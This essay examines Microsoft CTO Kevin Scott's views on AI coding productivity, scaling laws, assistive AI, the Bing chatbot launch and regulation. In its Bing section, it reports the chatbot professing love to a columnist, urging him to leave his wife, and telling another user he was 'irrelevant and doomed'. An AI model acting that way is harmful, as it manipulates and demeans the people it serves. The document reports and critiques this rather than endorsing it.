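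The economists attribute the gap to the work people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing and launching it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work. An elasticity below 1 means neither can easily replace the other, so even unlimited free code would increase releases only up to a point.

Scott made much the same argument in a San Francisco talk on June 1, 2026, five days after the date on He and colleagues' paper. According to Microsoft's *Five ways we're confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he said that faster coding exposes slower steps such as integration and governance, and that producing a lot with AI doesn't make the product valuable. He contrasted his own prototypes, which he builds from scratch, with the constrained products that most companies need. The paper's figures fit this contrast. Adopting AI raised output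 by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. But the newer repositories used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

A study of four large app marketplaces is harder to reconcile with the book's thesis. The supply of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months, and a larger share of them failed to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. Scott expected cheap tools to let people anywhere start businesses, but those businesses would also need customers. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which is where a farm or small manufacturer might gain most.

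Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes research in which less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, yet only the experienced programmers became more productive. Those data end in 2024, before the current coding agents. A study by He and colleagues, with data to April 2026, found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers, so the newer tools may have narrowed the gap. But even the juniors in that study were professional programmers, and the people Scott had in mind in 2020, such as the lumber manager's employees, would start with much less programming experience.

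## Scott's public statements on AI capability and risk

Scott's hopes for small firms and rural towns depend on AI models getting cheaper and more capable. He has argued in interviews for years that they will, mainly because models improve when companies train them with more computing power. When he discusses risk in those interviews, he tends to worry more about people failing to use AI than about what AI might do.

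### Scaling laws

The best-known evidence for his view of progress is a set of empirical scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as parameters, data and training compute grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published them in January 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's error in predicting text it had not seen. When neither model size nor the amount of data limited performance, the error was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute.

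With an exponent that small, steady progress requires large increases in compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining error by about 11% again. To halve the error, a lab would need about a million times as much compute.

So returns diminish from the start, in the ordinary sense. The law was useful because it let a lab train some small models, fit the curve and forecast how well a much larger model would predict text before paying for it. But the curve doesn't show which abilities a lower error will bring. A small drop in error might separate a model that can't write a working program from one that can, so usefulness could grow quickly while the error fell slowly.

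"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" appeared in 2020, six months after Microsoft's OpenAI deal, so the published paper can't have persuaded Scott. OpenAI's own researchers wrote it, though, and he may well have seen early versions of their curves. On No Priors in 2023, he said that results from both companies, which he could not discuss, had given him "pretty reasonable confidence that scale up was actually working". He also mentioned an OpenAI chart on which the compute behind leading models grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. The chart doesn't show how much that compute improved the models, so his case must have rested on the undisclosed results.

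### The case Scott made in 2024

By the summer of 2024, some people thought the gains were running out. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and more than a year later no model was clearly far ahead of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, argued that several companies had spent heavily and reached about the same level. Labs were also running short of good text to train on. A model's error in predicting text also can't fall forever, because nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next.

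Scott answered the skeptics that July in Sequoia Capital's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*. "Despite what other people think, we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale-up," he said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott Thinks LLM 'Scaling Laws' Will Hold Despite Criticism*, which took the quotation from Ars Technica. He seems to have meant that each new generation of models still greatly expanded what people could do with them, since the shape of the curve rules out the reading that each extra dollar bought the same reduction in error.

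Scott thought the timing of new models misled skeptics. A company has to build a supercomputer before it can train a model on it, so the public can see further progress only every couple of years. That is a fair reply to anyone who had lost patience after sixteen months, but it also makes his claim of continued progress hard to refute, because outsiders can't tell a pause between models from the end of progress.

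As positive evidence, Scott cited OpenAI's record. He said that before the 2019 deal OpenAI had forecast how models would become more general with scale, and that GPT-3 had matched the forecast. He implied that GPT-4 had too. Newer models were also nearing perfect scores on benchmarks within a generation of the tests' release. These are good reasons to expect another step in capability. However, Scott did not give the forecasts, so listeners could not check how closely the models had matched them.

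The cost of compute was also falling. Scott said that Nvidia's A100 chip gave about 3 to 3.5 times the performance per dollar of its predecessor, the V100, and that the H100 had improved on the A100 by nearly as much. Ten times the compute therefore no longer cost ten times as much. Cheaper chips let a company go further along the same curve before the next step becomes unaffordable.

Bill Coughran, a Sequoia partner who had worked with Scott at Google, asked him about the shortage of training data. Scott replied that quality mattered more than quantity. He discussed Microsoft's paper *Textbooks Are All You Need*, in which researchers trained a small coding model on carefully chosen, textbook-like material, and said labs were already using compute to generate training text. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on better methods, so a critic could say it partly concedes that scale alone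 is not enough.

The most practical part of the interview was about waste inside Microsoft. Product teams would look at the best available model, decide it was too fragile and expensive, and ask for a large pool of GPUs to build their own. They would end up with something a little cheaper at the same level of performance. Then the next frontier model would arrive and the project was "just doomed". Scott advised developers to design products so that they could swap in a new model when it came, and he pointed out that they could do this even if they doubted it was coming.

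Scott predicted that the next models would be cheaper, less fragile and able to do more complicated things. He would not say when they would arrive or how good they would be, which makes the prediction a weak test, since almost any improvement would have counted as a success. He also had a stake in the prediction because Microsoft sells the computing power. He admitted to "all kinds of bias" when discussing how many frontier models the world needs, and he warned that speculative spending on AI infrastructure might end the way earlier infrastructure booms had. He probably would have left that out if he had only wanted to sell compute.

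Scott has occasionally given a time frame. Every's *Microsoft’s CTO on How to Build Enduring Businesses in the AI Era* reports that Scott said in an interview at Microsoft's Build conference that he hoped a model able to "synthesize a Kevin Scott" would exist within two to three years. It is hard to say what would count as synthesizing him, since a model can already imitate how he talks, but that is different from doing his job.

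### What he said in 2025 and 2026

Scott then focused more on how people use the models. In *The Middle Innings of AI*, an essay about what 2025 would bring, he wrote that the early work of discovery and construction was giving way to "efficient scaling" and to finding out what the new capabilities were worth. *Microsoft CTO to AI startups* (Bishop, 2025) reports that he said startup founders at South Park Commons, a San Francisco community, were sitting on a "gigantic capability overhang". He meant that existing models can do far more than most products use them for. Microsoft's *Startups can do more right now with AI* adds that, in his view, experiments had never been cheaper.

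At a Cisco event in February 2026, Scott repeated that the industry was not yet at diminishing returns from scale, and said that progress had come faster than he would have predicted. According to the transcript, *Systems & AI* (2026), he also said it had been "relatively clear" seven years earlier that scaling laws would work. That would be early 2019, a few months before he told Nadella and Gates that he had been wrong to dismiss the labs' game-playing research. He may have been convinced by then, but only recently.

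Scott saw a reason to keep buying computers even though the overhang means customers aren't using what they have. He drew this conclusion from coding, where people come closest to using the models fully. He said that Microsoft's most ambitious teams were spending about $150,000 a year on inference, which means running a finished model, and that only a tiny share of developers had that kind of access. If other workers catch up with them, demand will grow enormously, but the overhang makes it uncertain whether they will.

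In June 2026 Scott explained why AI had advanced further in coding than in anything else. Some years earlier, he said, Altman had called to tell him that GPT could write code and that the code worked 35% of the time. Scott said code is easy to check. A compiler shows whether it is well formed, tests show whether it does the job, and a model can write many of the tests. The lab can train on the results of these checks, on experts' preferences among solutions, and on feedback from developers using the product.

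Particle physics has no such loop. A model can propose an experiment, but specialists must set it up on scarce, very expensive equipment, and the results come back mainly through published papers. In *5 Ways We're Confusing AI Capability and AI Reality* (2026), a transcript of the talk, Scott tells developers to expect slow progress in such fields unless researchers find a workaround, such as accurate simulators.

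This forecast is better than the one from 2024 because it also covers where AI should improve slowly, so it could be proved wrong. It also relies less on scale. The feedback loop explains why two fields can progress at different speeds even when both use the same large model. Scott added that the problems of deployment "don't go away just as a function of scaling up an AI model".

### What later progress supports

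Models kept improving after July 2024. The code that worked 35% of the time came from earlier, less capable models than those used at the software firm He and colleagues studied, where AI now writes most of the proposed code changes. Scott was right that the next models would be more reliable and take on harder work, and the people who thought progress had leveled out were wrong.

Scott's explanation of what caused the growth in capabilities is less well supported. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of designing and training models, has been the main source of that growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

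The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. If that is right, many of these much stronger models were trained with at most five times as much compute. Under the 2020 law, that increase should reduce the error by only about 8%. This comparison is rough because it involves models from two companies and relies on an outsider's estimate for GPT-4, but it fits Kaplan's view that most of the improvement came from something other than more compute.

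None of this shows that the returns to compute had diminished. To test that, a lab would have to train a much larger model with the same methods. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One likely reason is that researchers find better methods by running many experiments, each of which needs GPUs. So Scott's practical conclusion, that a company should keep investing in computing power, has held up better than his explanation of why the models improve.

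### Assisting people and the cost of delay

Scott told Sequoia that Microsoft deliberately chose the name Copilot for its AI products. He wanted the company's developers to build technology that was "assistive, not substitutive", helping people with mental work and leaving them in charge of it. He also had practical reasons. It is easier to make a model reliable in a narrow job than to build a general agent that acts for someone without supervision, and a user who sees an agent make bad mistakes may not try it again for a long time.

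So the preference is partly a judgment about what worked in 2024, and it could change as agents improve. His June 2026 remarks on autonomy are consistent with that. Microsoft quotes him as calling autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream" because people will always have to supervise these systems. In the fuller transcript, he is talking about the many things that regulation will always require a person to oversee. He then says nobody will hand work to fully autonomous systems until they are trustworthy, which suggests that people might do so afterward. Microsoft's shortened version makes him sound more opposed to autonomy than he was.

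His argument about aging societies is also hard to reconcile with the preference. At the Cisco event he said that a friend who runs a school in Japan had told him the country's number of high school graduates was at its peak and would fall every year from then on. Many other rich countries face the same decline, so fewer workers will have to support more old people, and Scott thinks AI arrived just in time to help. But to make up for the missing workers, AI will have to do some jobs in place of people. That substitution may be welcome where there is nobody to hire, though employers who can find workers may use the same systems to avoid paying them.

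Scott's strongest feeling about risk is that delaying AI harms people. He told Sequoia about his mother, who went to a rural Virginia emergency room six times in a few weeks before anyone traced her symptoms to a change in her medication. When he gave GPT-4 her symptoms and medical record, it recommended the blood test that the doctors should have ordered. He did not blame the doctors, who were overworked. He got her to a specialist 400 miles away and pointed out that most patients in her position have nobody who can do that.

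The story shows what a patient can lose when a useful tool goes unused, but not how often GPT-4 would have helped. Scott already knew what had gone wrong when he ran the test. To judge whether waiting does more harm than using GPT-4, a hospital would also need to know how often the model misses a diagnosis or sends healthy people for treatment.

Scott's comparison also depends on which harms he chooses to weigh. In that interview, his example was a chatbot saying something that hurt his feelings, and he called such disputes "effectively noise", while adding that people's feelings matter. An offensive answer does look small next to a missed diagnosis. The argument would be much harder to make if the harm were large and irreversible, because a hospital could still adopt a delayed tool next year, although the delay would harm patients who needed it this year.

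### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users early access to a new Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. During a conversation of more than two hours, the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. When Roose asked Scott about the exchange, Scott called it "part of the learning process" and said he was glad it was happening in public, according to *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. He added that Microsoft could not have found such behavior "in the lab".

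Scott's point has some merit, because employees testing a search engine are unlikely to spend two hours asking it about its hidden desires, while members of the public will try almost anything. But Microsoft may not have needed a public launch to discover the problem. Fortune (2023) reported that months earlier, a previous version had sent similar messages to a user in India named Gupta, telling him, "You are irrelevant and doomed." That also happened outside the lab, so it doesn't contradict what Scott said. It does weaken his defense of the launch, because the earlier test had apparently already exposed the problem and Microsoft released the chatbot without fixing it.

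### Regulation, control and the 2026 slowdown proposals

Three months after the Bing episode, Scott told No Priors that he welcomed talk of regulation. He compared AI to electricity, where power stations have to be safe and the current shouldn't burn down the house. He wanted most rules to apply to particular uses of a model, with further safeguards around the largest models. He said Microsoft used software to filter what users sent to a model and what came back, and that each product had its own protections.

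Safeguards of this kind work only while the company controls how people reach the model. Scott said the big models "don't get distributed to the world by themselves", which was true of GPT-4, but anyone can download an open model and run it without the filters. He was excited about open models, though safety was his biggest question about them, and he hoped their developers would build the protections. Speaking as a citizen and not as Microsoft's technology chief, he said he did not expect the other big labs to do anything unsafe.

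In the same conversation he objected to "starting from pessimism first" and said there was no historical precedent for getting AI's benefits that way. His own comparison to electricity suggests otherwise. Electricity became safe enough for every home partly because engineers, insurers and governments thought hard about fires and electrocution, and their caution did not prevent people from benefiting from it.

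Scott warned early about concentrated power. In a 2019 conversation with Lex Fridman, recorded before Microsoft announced the OpenAI deal, he said that a handful of companies in a few cities must not make all the decisions about AI, and that it had to be a platform with millions of people building on it. In 2026 he said he was especially proud that anyone could now sign up and build on powerful models. Microsoft and OpenAI did much to make that possible. But access is only half of what he asked for in 2019, since customers don't decide how the companies train the models or what the models will refuse to do.

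When the Cisco interviewer asked for a pessimistic scenario, Scott said there were many and chose one about triviality, in which people use AI to distract themselves and neglect important problems. He said AI was still only a tool and that its future depended on what people chose to do with it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sounded more alarmed in November 2026. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) reports that he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability. The fast feedback loops Scott had described in June help make this possible, because AI research consists largely of writing and testing code. Scott had presented them to developers as a guide to where products would improve soonest.

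Eight weeks after Scott's talk, workers at the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Scott does not appear to have taken a public position on the statement. In 2023 he wanted technology companies to agree on "some sensible things" before regulation was in place. Those could include such tools, but he was talking about making products safe to release, while the 2026 statement was about slowing the development of the models themselves.
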